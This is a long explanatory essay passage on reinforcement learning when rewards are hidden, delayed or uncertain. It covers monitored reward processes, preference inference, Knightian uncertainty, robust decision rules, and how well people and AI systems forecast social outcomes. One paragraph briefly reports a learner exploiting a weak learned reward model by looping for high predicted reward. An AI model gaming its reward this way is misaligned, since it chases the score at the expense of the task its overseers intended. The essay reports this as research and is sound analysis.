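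Sometimes a simple test is enough to find out the reward. A robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see every ball, but it has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. In a harder case, an agent pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so ruins the paperclips. The agent should therefore open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep it closed.

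Learning is impossible if two possible worlds look identical whatever the agent does but reward opposite actions. Kosoy therefore considers only rewards that depend on differences the agent could in principle detect. For each such reward, she proves that some experiment gives an estimate that is right on average, though any single estimate may be far off. She also proves a limit on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, provided no mistake is irreversible.

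Monitored decision processes, a related model, separate the reward from the monitor that reports it. The monitor either passes on the true reward or returns a blank. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor going home, after which the monitor returns blanks but the task stays the same. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's abandoned learner did not separate the reward from the report, so it treated the caregiver's absence as a reward of zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can press a button to see its rewards but is penalized while the monitor is on. The best policy is to leave the monitor off, but the agent can learn this only by first turning it on.

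If the monitor never reveals some reward, no method can guarantee the best policy. Kazemipour and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go to a snake, to some gold bars, or to something it will never see, which may be a snake or a treasure chest. Their algorithm observes every reward it can and treats the rest as if they were as low as possible, so the agent takes the gold even if the unseen object is the chest. Across about four dozen benchmarks, the algorithm learned faster than earlier ones.

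The founder is in a different position from that agent. She can find out how any one product sells by launching it, but she can afford only one launch and cannot undo it. Kosoy's limit on losses does not cover irreversible mistakes, and Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm needs repeated attempts. If the founder assumed the worst about every untried product, she would never launch anything.

### What behaviour reveals about wants

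If purchases are the reward, sales records measure it directly. A system meant to do what is good for people has to know what they want, and their behaviour is weaker evidence of that than sales records are of purchases. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never determine the reward.

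A person's behaviour π can be modelled as the result of a reward R and a planner p, which turns wants into actions: p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. Take a student who pays for a budgeting app and never opens it. He may want to save money but be forgetful. He may have wanted only to feel responsible, and paying for the app gave him that feeling. He may even want the opposite of everything he seems to want and always choose the action that serves his wants worst.

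Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the last one, absurd as it sounds. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to that length, and "he wants to do exactly what he does" is shorter than any realistic account of human bias. Watching the student in more situations won't help either, because the proof already assumes an observer who can predict his behaviour perfectly. The argument about simplicity is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language.

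People understand one another's motives fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that humans must share assumptions about how desires lead to actions. A model trained on human writing may pick up many of these assumptions, though behaviour alone cannot confirm them. The founder often doesn't need them, because she only needs to know whether students will pay for the app, and she could predict that without knowing why they pay.

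### Decisions that allow one attempt

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called public decisions of this kind wicked problems. Unlike Hogarth's wicked learning environments, where feedback is missing or misleading, these problems resist trial and error altogether. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. The effects spread for decades, so no test can show immediately or conclusively whether the plan was good. Planners also cannot list every possible solution beforehand, and cities differ enough that a solution used in one may not fit another.

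The founder's launch is also hard to reverse, and nobody else has sold quite the same thing to the same people. But she has an agreed measure of success, which Rittel and Webber's planners lack. Their account is a description rather than a proof, and it exaggerates how little one case can teach about another. Many cities have built motorways, and later planners can study the results. Planners can also divide some decisions into smaller ones, for example by closing a street to cars for a weekend before closing it permanently.

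### Acting on partial knowledge

People start companies and run election campaigns without solving any of these problems. They rely on analogy, theory and small trials, and an AI system could do the same.

The founder might know that a similar service for lorry parts sold well, which helps if farmers resemble lorry owners in the ways that matter. She might also reason that an idle combine harvester costs its owner money every day at harvest time, so the owner will pay for speed. This is knowledge of a mechanism, a kind of assumption she cannot get from records. Or she could put up a web page with a price and take orders before building the service. Like weighing a few of the balls, this takes a little effort and reveals part of the reward, though early orders may come from unusually keen customers, and she cannot learn from them how rivals will react.

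She also needs much less than an exact sales figure. If exactly one of her three ideas would succeed, advice that identified the right idea half the time would raise her chances from a third, the result of choosing at random, to a half. Such advice is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that records are compatible with several answers but not that those answers are equally likely. Someone who understands how free trials persuade customers could have good reason to prefer one explanation of the records in the table to the other.

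A learned model can also stand in for people who are absent. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second learner a neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and its predictions replaced those rewards after the caregiver left. This learner reached the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It also kept improving on grids with five obstacles after training with only one. But when the network had seen only a twelfth of the data, the learner found loops that earned high predicted rewards, and it reached the square less often. More data fixed this in a tiny grid with one caregiver, who always wanted the same thing. But a market contains many people who want different things, and some of them will not know what they want until they see the product.

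## Knightian uncertainty and the assumptions of reinforcement learning

The founder's launch may depend on a rival nobody has heard of or a use for the product nobody has imagined. Economists have argued for a century about whether a forecaster can sensibly assign probabilities to such things. This matters for reinforcement learning because its objective is the average reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

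### Knight, Keynes and Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases where someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody knows this, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to a group. One of his examples of risk is the bursting of champagne bottles. The share that burst hardly varies, so champagne makers can treat the loss as a cost like glass or labour. Similarly, no one can say whether a particular building will burn down, but an insurer who covers thousands can turn fire losses into a fixed cost.

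Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty less sharply than many later writers. He thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity in groups, and that one person's past judgements form a rough group. He also held that the distinction makes no practical difference in a single decision, because people form an estimate and act on it as they would on a known probability. By this reasoning, the distinction matters less for a founder who stakes everything once than for an insurer or a training run, which depend on many comparable instances.

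Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, described degrees of uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. But he saw no scientific basis for assigning any probability to the price of copper in twenty years or the date when a new invention will become obsolete: "We simply do not know." People still have to act, so they assume that the present will continue, trust current prices and copy the majority. A model that learns to predict what investors will think of a business plan would be learning to copy the majority.

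Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued against the idea that people's choices always reveal probabilities. In the version Econport describes, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of the next ball wins $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. But when they can bet on two colours, many prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

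No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies P(red) > P(black). The second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red). Ellsberg thought that reasonable people choose this way deliberately. The strength of this preference is less clear. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, looked for the point at which people become indifferent between the two kinds of bet, and found that dislike of unknown odds was only a secondary phenomenon.

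### Known outcomes and unlisted ones

People who bet on Ellsberg's urn know that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Economists call it ambiguity when people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Unawareness means not having thought of an outcome at all, such as drawing a ball of a fourth color. Jaffe (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty*, calls unawareness much more severe than ambiguity. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, applies only to possibilities that someone has stated.

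Writers use "Knightian uncertainty" for both ambiguity and unforeseen events, which causes some of the disagreement about it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty*, defines it as the inability to assign probabilities to imaginable outcomes, which is ambiguity. Knight was also mostly concerned with ambiguity, but he added, almost as an afterthought, events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgement.

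The founder faces ambiguity about how many farmers would pay for a gearbox delivered the next morning. Any example of her unawareness is slightly misleading, because writing a possibility down adds it to the list of possibilities.

### Acting on unknown probabilities

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Action B gives the same reward with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. Someone who treats every value in that range as equally likely (a uniform prior) calculates an expected reward of 0.45 for B and chooses it.

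Maxmin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, gives the other answer. It replaces the single probability distribution with a set C of distributions and picks the action whose worst expected utility is highest:

choose a to maximise min over p in C of Eₚ[u(a)]

The worst case is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so the rule picks A. The rule also explains Ellsberg's bettors, because a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn holds, while a bet on black might have no chance of winning. But a cautious person who wants to limit possible regret would take B, because choosing A could forgo 0.3 and choosing B only 0.2.

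Robust Markov decision processes apply the same idea to a series of decisions. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. In the robust version, every state s and action a has a set P(s, a) of possible transition probabilities, and the value of a state is

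V(s) = maxₐ min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

The agent chooses the best action assuming the worst-case probabilities for each one. This pessimism compounds over successive steps. If a project pays only after two successes in a row, the worst-case probability of payment falls to 0.16 for A and 0.04 for B, so B now looks a quarter as good as A instead of half as good.

Pessimism can also prevent learning. If an agent can choose between A and B a thousand times, a few dozen tries of B would roughly show its average reward. But in the worst case that average is 0.2, which is 0.2 less than A's. A maxmin agent therefore never tries B, even if B's average reward is really 0.7.

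Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is an attempt to combine worst-case reasoning with learning. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every observation, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions. It can specify, for instance, that every second customer buys, and leave what the other customers do unspecified. The agent puts a prior over several such partial hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each. An agent with the separate hypothesis "B yields at least 0.6" therefore has a reason to test B. Under suitable conditions, if one partial hypothesis is true, the agent learns to get at least the reward it guarantees, even when the rest of the world is too complicated to model.

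### A lawsuit nobody considered

Now suppose that A also carries an unforeseen 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit that costs 50. A's true expected payoff is then 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.01 × 50, or about −0.10. Maxmin still picks A, because no distribution in its set includes a lawsuit. If B carries this risk instead, B is worth about −0.05 at the middle of its range, but the uniform prior still picks B, because it too covers only the outcomes that someone thought to list.

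An obvious repair is to add an outcome called "something else". If it has the same probability and the same loss under both actions, it lowers their values by nearly the same amount without changing their ranking. If its loss has no limit, maxmin rates every action as infinitely bad and so can't rank them. The extra outcome helps only when the chooser has some idea which action is more exposed to surprises. Infra-Bayesianism comes closer to solving the problem, because its hypotheses can leave much of the world unspecified, but the agent still needs a reward for whatever it might observe.

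*Presbyter takes Knight*, an editorial on insurance, identifies the same limit. Using a model of unprecedented legal changes, it finds that Bayesian forecasting can cope with Knightian uncertainty and breaks down only in specifying the sample space, the list of possible outcomes.

### The charge against reinforcement learning

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning excludes unlisted outcomes by definition. They want agents that succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could foresee. Their example is the zebra mussel. Ships carried it in their ballast tanks from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in the late 1980s, and it spread fast there although it had evolved in different waters.

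Lehman and colleagues begin with the Markov decision process, whose transition probabilities and rewards are fixed. The usual theory also assumes that the agent will work in the same environment where it trained. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but Lehman and colleagues argue that someone still has to state in advance what may vary and by how much. Bounded-parameter processes, for example, replace exact probabilities with intervals like B's, but a person has to specify the intervals. Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly, but the new tasks normally come from the same distribution as the old ones.

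They also call reinforcement learning "time-blind", for four reasons:

- The theory treats the world as frozen, so nothing new appears after training.
- The discount factor γ makes distant events negligible. With γ at 0.99, a disaster 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one.
- Episodes are separate. A robot that wears out its motors to finish slightly sooner gains in every episode and breaks down earlier.
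- Training mixes old and recent experience without dates, so the agent cannot study how its own mistakes have changed.

These criticisms apply to some cases more than others. Discounting is not a problem for a language model that receives one score per answer, because γ is then 1. The assumption that episodes are separate is a more serious problem for the founder, who cannot reset the world between launches.

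Lehman and colleagues criticise how reinforcement learning handles risk, because its usual objective is an average. A taxi that takes 40 minutes give or take 5 scores the same as one that takes 40 give or take 20, though a traveller with a plane to catch would prefer the first. Averages over single agents also hide failures that happen together. If hundreds of self-driving cars run the same policy, one rare kind of weather can stop them all on the same day. Some methods penalise variance or bad cases, but they measure variance only over the situations in training. Lehman and colleagues compare this to the subprime mortgage crisis, when lenders optimised against a model in which defaults could not all rise together.

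They call the usual approach anticipate-and-train. Engineers collect varied problems, add the new ones they can imagine, train a single policy on all of them and release it into a changing world. The alternative is diversify-and-filter, which they see in evolution, markets and science. A population keeps producing different strategies, and events that nobody had to predict eliminate the ones that fail.

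That method produces robustness through many failures. The mussels are a striking example partly because they survived. Species that died in the ballast tanks, or soon after arriving, are not used as examples. Even species that survive for a long time can die out, as trilobites did after more than 200 million years. People across an economy can learn from a thousand failed companies, but each founder still loses their own. A developer could run many different AI agents at once and keep the best, but this selection could happen only as fast as new events tested the agents.

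Lehman and colleagues hypothesise that a reward model may score a truly original solution too low because the solution is so unlike the answers the model was trained on. Training would then discourage the originality that developers want. To test this, Lehman and colleagues suggest adding correct but unusual solutions to a benchmark for reward models.

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, propose testing the broader problem with games whose rules change without warning. For example, the rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. In a harder version, an agent trains on chess and its variants and then has to play poker or backgammon after five to ten demonstration games. The paper reports no results for these tests. Language models' training data already includes the rules of backgammon, so newly invented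 games would test them better.

### The Bayesian reply

The economist Milton Friedman denied that Knight's distinction was valid. In a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, he proposed treating people as if they assigned a numerical probability to "every conceivable event". The word "conceivable" limits his claim to events that someone can describe. Lehman and colleagues respond with the example of a caveman who has no concept of a computer but has to estimate the year the graphics processor will be invented.

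The AI safety researcher Nate Soares defends the Bayesian view in *Knightian uncertainty a rejection of the MMEU rule*, where MMEU is his abbreviation for maximising minimum expected utility. He argues that refusing to bet is itself a choice, so everyone has to turn their uncertainty into a decision, and that the MMEU rule does this badly.

In one of his examples there are two boxes, and the player does not know which one is on the table. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. Drawer A loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, but in the worse box its prize is large enough (more than $99,200) to bring its average above $2. A player who follows maxmin assumes the worse box and opens drawer A. The rule applies worst-case reasoning only to which box is there, so the player accepts a 99% chance of losing $1,000. In another example, a tennis match has ended and the bettor does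 not know who won. If the bettor's set of probabilities contains only 0 and 1, a bettor who follows maxmin refuses odds of a billion to one on either player.

Soares thinks an agent's caution should be expressed in its utilities. If losing $898 would hurt disproportionately, that loss should have a lower utility, and an agent that maximizes expected utility will then decline the bet. The same approach handles the taxi example, since a large penalty for missing the plane gives the more punctual taxi a higher expected utility.

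This is a convincing account of how a person should choose. In reinforcement learning, however, the utilities are the reward function, and someone has to write it or collect the data for it. A designer who never thought of the lawsuit cannot penalize it. Soares's remedy therefore works for known dangers but still depends on the designer to anticipate the others, which Lehman and colleagues say is the problem.

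*A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) keeps Knight's distinction but models the uncertainty as a Bayesian belief about the parameter that governs future income. Whether this uncertainty amounts to ordinary risk depends on how well a person can smooth consumption, which means spreading spending evenly over good and bad years. An investor with a hundred companies can do this far better than the founder of one, so the founder may have good reason for caution that looks excessive to outsiders.

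Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, takes a middle position in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. He suggests reporting a belief as X per cent true, Y per cent false and Z per cent Knightian, where Z covers the possibility that one's whole picture of the question is flawed. For example, a person who was asked 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could not have named computer science as the rival, because the field did not exist. Ngo would estimate Z from the kind of evidence behind a belief, such as how many successful predictions the person who holds it has already made.

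He adds that Z often makes little difference to decisions, because a possibility nobody can conceive of gives no guidance on what to do. This fits with the fact that adding an equal allowance for "something else" to A and B leaves their ranking unchanged. Actions that keep options open are the exception. Lehman and colleagues mention an aircraft that carries more fuel than its route requires, which helps in many emergencies the crew need not foresee. Similarly, the founder could rent her warehouse by the month.

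### What pretrained models already know

Lehman and colleagues' test case is a self-driving car that has trained only in the United States and then drives in Britain without further training. They called this "exceedingly ambitious" in January 2025, although human drivers manage it with some discomfort.

The British driving case does not isolate unawareness, which is what they care about. Engineers already know that the British drive on the left and could prepare the car with mirrored roads in a simulator. A car that failed would show weak generalisation or a lack of data rather than unawareness. The ban on further training is also stricter than a company needs. If a few weeks of training on British roads fixed the problem, the obstacle would be the cost of those weeks. Another of their examples comes closer to isolating unawareness. In it, a car meets a trailer carrying traffic lights as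 cargo, which no engineer has anticipated.

Large pretrained models weaken the argument of Lehman and colleagues in a different way. A model trained on much of the internet may be familiar with events that the designer of a training environment never considered, since its data includes a good deal about lawsuits, unusual cargo and Knight. Lehman and colleagues concede that broad data and large networks capture a surprising range of behaviour, and that everyday tasks may not require much else. They cite ARC, a set of puzzles designed to need skills with little support in the training data, but they acknowledge that language models had failed at it only "until recently".

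So such a model leaves fewer outcomes unlisted than their account of the Markov decision process suggests. Some remain, because no text written before an invention describes how people will use it. A model may also know about an event and still respond badly to it, and they doubt that reasoning learned from text will work in situations unlike any in the text.

### How much of the difficulty is Knightian

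If the founder could repeat her launch thousands of times from the same starting point and see each sales figure within a second, she would soon have observed frequencies in place of her unknown probabilities. She would not need to list what might happen, because each sales figure would reflect everything that affected sales, including causes nobody had thought of. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes likewise needs someone to observe the result, but nobody has to foresee it.

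Even if nothing unforeseen could happen, it would still take thousands of launches to tell a method that succeeds 12 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Delay and noise are therefore enough to make this kind of training impractical, even without Knightian uncertainty. The rentosertib trial comes close to this case.

Knightian uncertainty matters more when a prediction replaces the result. A reward model or simulator that scores the farm-parts service before launch can reflect only what its makers or its training data covered. Knightian uncertainty also makes delay worse, because the world changes while the results come in. The investor who backs a hundred companies at once gets twenty results a year. If each result lost half its relevance every five years, for example, the investor's evidence would never exceed the equivalent of about 150 fresh results, whereas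 in a stable world it would keep accumulating until there was enough.

How much of the difficulty comes from each cause is a matter of judgement, because the causes interact and some outcomes may be hard to predict even when everyone knows the possibilities. Delay, noise and the cost of each attempt seem to account for most of it in the majority of tasks considered so far. Knightian uncertainty probably contributes almost nothing when a shop sets next week's prices. Its share is largest for choices such as a research direction, whose value may depend on discoveries that nobody has yet made.

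## How predictable social outcomes are, in experiments and forecasting contests

A prediction can replace the founder's launch as a source of reward only if it is accurate enough. Researchers have measured how well people and models predict hit songs, school grades, births and elections. The predictions ranged from barely better than guessing to accurate enough to be useful.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

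Sales charts record only one history, so they can't show whether a hit was bound to succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

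The songs and the mix of people were the same in every world, so differences between worlds had to come from chance and from the way early choices influenced later ones. To measure unpredictability, the researchers averaged the difference in a song's market share across every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 1, 3 and 5 per cent of the downloads in three worlds would score about 2.7 percentage points. Scores were higher when people could see the download counts than when they chose independently, and higher still in a second experiment that listed the songs by popularity. The gap between hits and flops was also wider in the second experiment.

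A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how copying can make one of two equally good songs more popular than the other. Each song starts with one download, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first song's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. Knowing more about the songs would not help anyone predict where, but seeing the early downloads would. If the first song gets 70 of the next 100 downloads, there is a 95 per cent chance that its final share will be between about 60 and 78 per cent. The participants in the experiment copied each other less than the listeners in this model do.

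Quality, which the researchers measured by a song's share among the people who chose independently, still affected success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but nearly any other result was possible. So a reward model that predicted private tastes perfectly would help a record company avoid the worst songs but could not reliably pick the hit from several good ones.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, researchers inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real, an example of performative prediction. The market as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the best songs recovered.

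Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where reviews and advertising add to it. That seems likely for music, but a farmer with a broken combine harvester probably cares less about what other farmers have bought, so the founder's sales may depend less on early luck.

### Predicting individual lives

The Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction with much richer data, from a study of 4,242 families with children born in large US cities around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. As Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 160 teams used the data to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's grades and grit, the household's material hardship and whether it was evicted, and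 whether the main caregiver lost a job or took part in job training. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average for everyone)

An R² of 0 means that predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means that they are perfect. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, even these scores overstate how much the predictions reduce the typical error. With an R² of 0.19, the root-mean-square error is only 10 per cent smaller than from guessing the average every time, because √(1 − 0.19) is 0.9.

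The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The regression was more accurate than many of the entries. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that another method would not have helped much.

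To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error comes from wrongly estimating the average outcome for such people. A girl given the pseudonym Bella had a predicted grade average of 3.06 out of 4 and an actual average of 1.50. After the last measurement, at age nine, her father died and her mother became depressed. A boy given the pseudonym Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 and an actual average of 1.75. During the one term that counted, he studied in the basement, where he played video games.

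Data on more families would reduce only the learning error. More facts about each family would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder. A linear model with 1,000 variables and all their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters to estimate, but a study like this follows a few thousand families.

### What a low score proves

"Irreducible" here means irreducible with these variables. Anyone who had telephoned Bella's family when she was 14 could have made a better prediction. The Challenge shows that hundreds of researchers using the methods of 2017 could not predict these six outcomes well from this dataset, but it doesn't limit how well a predictor with other information could do.

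A more recent contest shows how much the choice of information matters. In *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One dataset contained official records on about four million people for training, and the other contained survey answers from about a thousand. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. The best model reached 0.59 with the official records and 0.76 with the survey. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises its score, but the survey-based model also did better when the researchers tested both on the same people.

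The survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children. Predictions based on that answer alone had an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for a language model trained on the official records. This fits Hayek's view that statistics leave out much of what individuals know, and suggests that the founder should ask some farmers what they would do. However, people may know less about their plans for gearboxes than about their plans for children.

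Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on predictive performance by simulating the role of chance in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure. It was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, so better data or methods might still close some of the gap. The estimate could be too low because it treats differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, although a doctor could measure some of them. It could also be too high because it leaves out other kinds of chance, such as a couple's unexpected separation.

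The music experiment shows a practical limit on prediction rather than an absolute one. The paper reporting it makes a stronger claim, that no amount of knowledge about the songs or participants would remove the unpredictability. This holds for a predictor who knows the songs and what the participants are like as a group. But different people entered each world, in a different order. Someone who knew every person's tastes and the order of arrival might have predicted much more, though nobody has such knowledge of a real market.

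### Political experts and the five-year horizon

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the average expert did little better than assigning every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended past trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, approaching chance at about five years.

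Tetlock later helped run a large forecasting tournament for volunteers. The most accurate 2 per cent, whom he called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead better than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days ahead. This shows that forecasting skill is real. But most of the questions closed within about a year, which is shorter than the founder's eighteen months, so the tournament provides little evidence about five-year forecasts.

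### How AI forecasters compare with people

Forecasting avoids one of the main difficulties with social rewards, because a forecaster can learn the outcome of an event, such as an election, without taking part in it. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Before the November 2026 Senate election in Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52 per cent chance, while prices on the betting site Polymarket implied 43 per cent. Turek won, so the superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, was (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Polymarket's was (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the superforecasters also had the better average score over 16 races, a result that holds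 whoever won the undecided seat in Alaska. Good Judgment sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. The 16 races also took place on one night under the same national mood, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

If an event really has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q, so an honest forecast has the best expected score. The second term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, so scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared without adjusting for difficulty.

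ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, applies such an adjustment. As Epoch AI explains, its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases, for example about share prices. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters.

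By July 2026 that gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models and searches for current information, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which are the harder test of judgement because they often concern one-off events.

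There are two good objections to the claim of parity. First, the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment, a competitor, emphasizes this in *Not So Fast*, but the institute itself lists it as a caveat. Second, forecasters on market questions can see the market's price and copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, finds that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, beat that price by a significant margin after correcting for the number of tests, so equal scores on those questions may partly reflect equal skill at copying.

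A contest with live human opponents gives a similar result. In the summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. So by the end of 2026, the best AI systems forecast public events over weeks or months about as well as very good human forecasters.

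### Training on questions that already have answers

Forecasting also suits the group method of reinforcement learning much better than the founder's launch does. A model can make eight forecasts of the same election, and trainers can score them all against one result, because a forecast made in training does not change the election. Trainers also don't have to wait for the result if they use questions that closed after the model's training data ends.

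Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model in this way. They gave it 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines from before the forecast date, plus 100,000 questions generated by a program. The reward was the negative of the Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven forecasts per question. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151.

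The standard version of GRPO made Turtel and colleagues' model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 90 per cent and 100 per cent. If the event happens, the second forecast scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, the second forecast scores 0.19 lower, so the honest forecast scores higher on average. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, and with two forecasts this turns either gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The overconfident forecast then gets the +1 nine times out of ten, and the size of its rare loss no longer matters. With standard GRPO, 39 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent. Leaving out the division cut this to 8 per cent, though the model then sometimes produced gibberish, which they reduced with extra penalties.

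A model can learn only so much from headlines that someone else has selected. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 2,100 questions that could search the web during training. The match between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies improved by about a third, and it searched less often. Without access to market prices, it scored 0.254 on 265 new questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025.

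That result is weaker than it sounds, because answering "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.25 and beaten both models. The researchers had left out questions that traders considered nearly settled, but the market price still scored 0.189. When the models were given the market price, their scores moved close to its score, and none reliably beat it. Training on resolved questions clearly improves calibration, but there is much less evidence so far that it teaches a model anything about the world that traders don't already know.

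### Leaked answers and lucky bets

Training and testing on past events works only if the model has no access to the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how easily outcomes can leak. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but publishers update old pages without changing the date. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Models also sometimes contain information about events after their official cutoff date.

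The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", which a person might have asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known dataset had this kind of flaw.

Contests also reward gambling. A forecaster who thinks an election is a toss-up can put all the probability on one candidate and answer all related questions as if that candidate had won. This gives a worse score on average than honest forecasts, but a better chance of finishing first. With hundreds of entrants, some of the apparent skill at the top of a leaderboard is probably luck.

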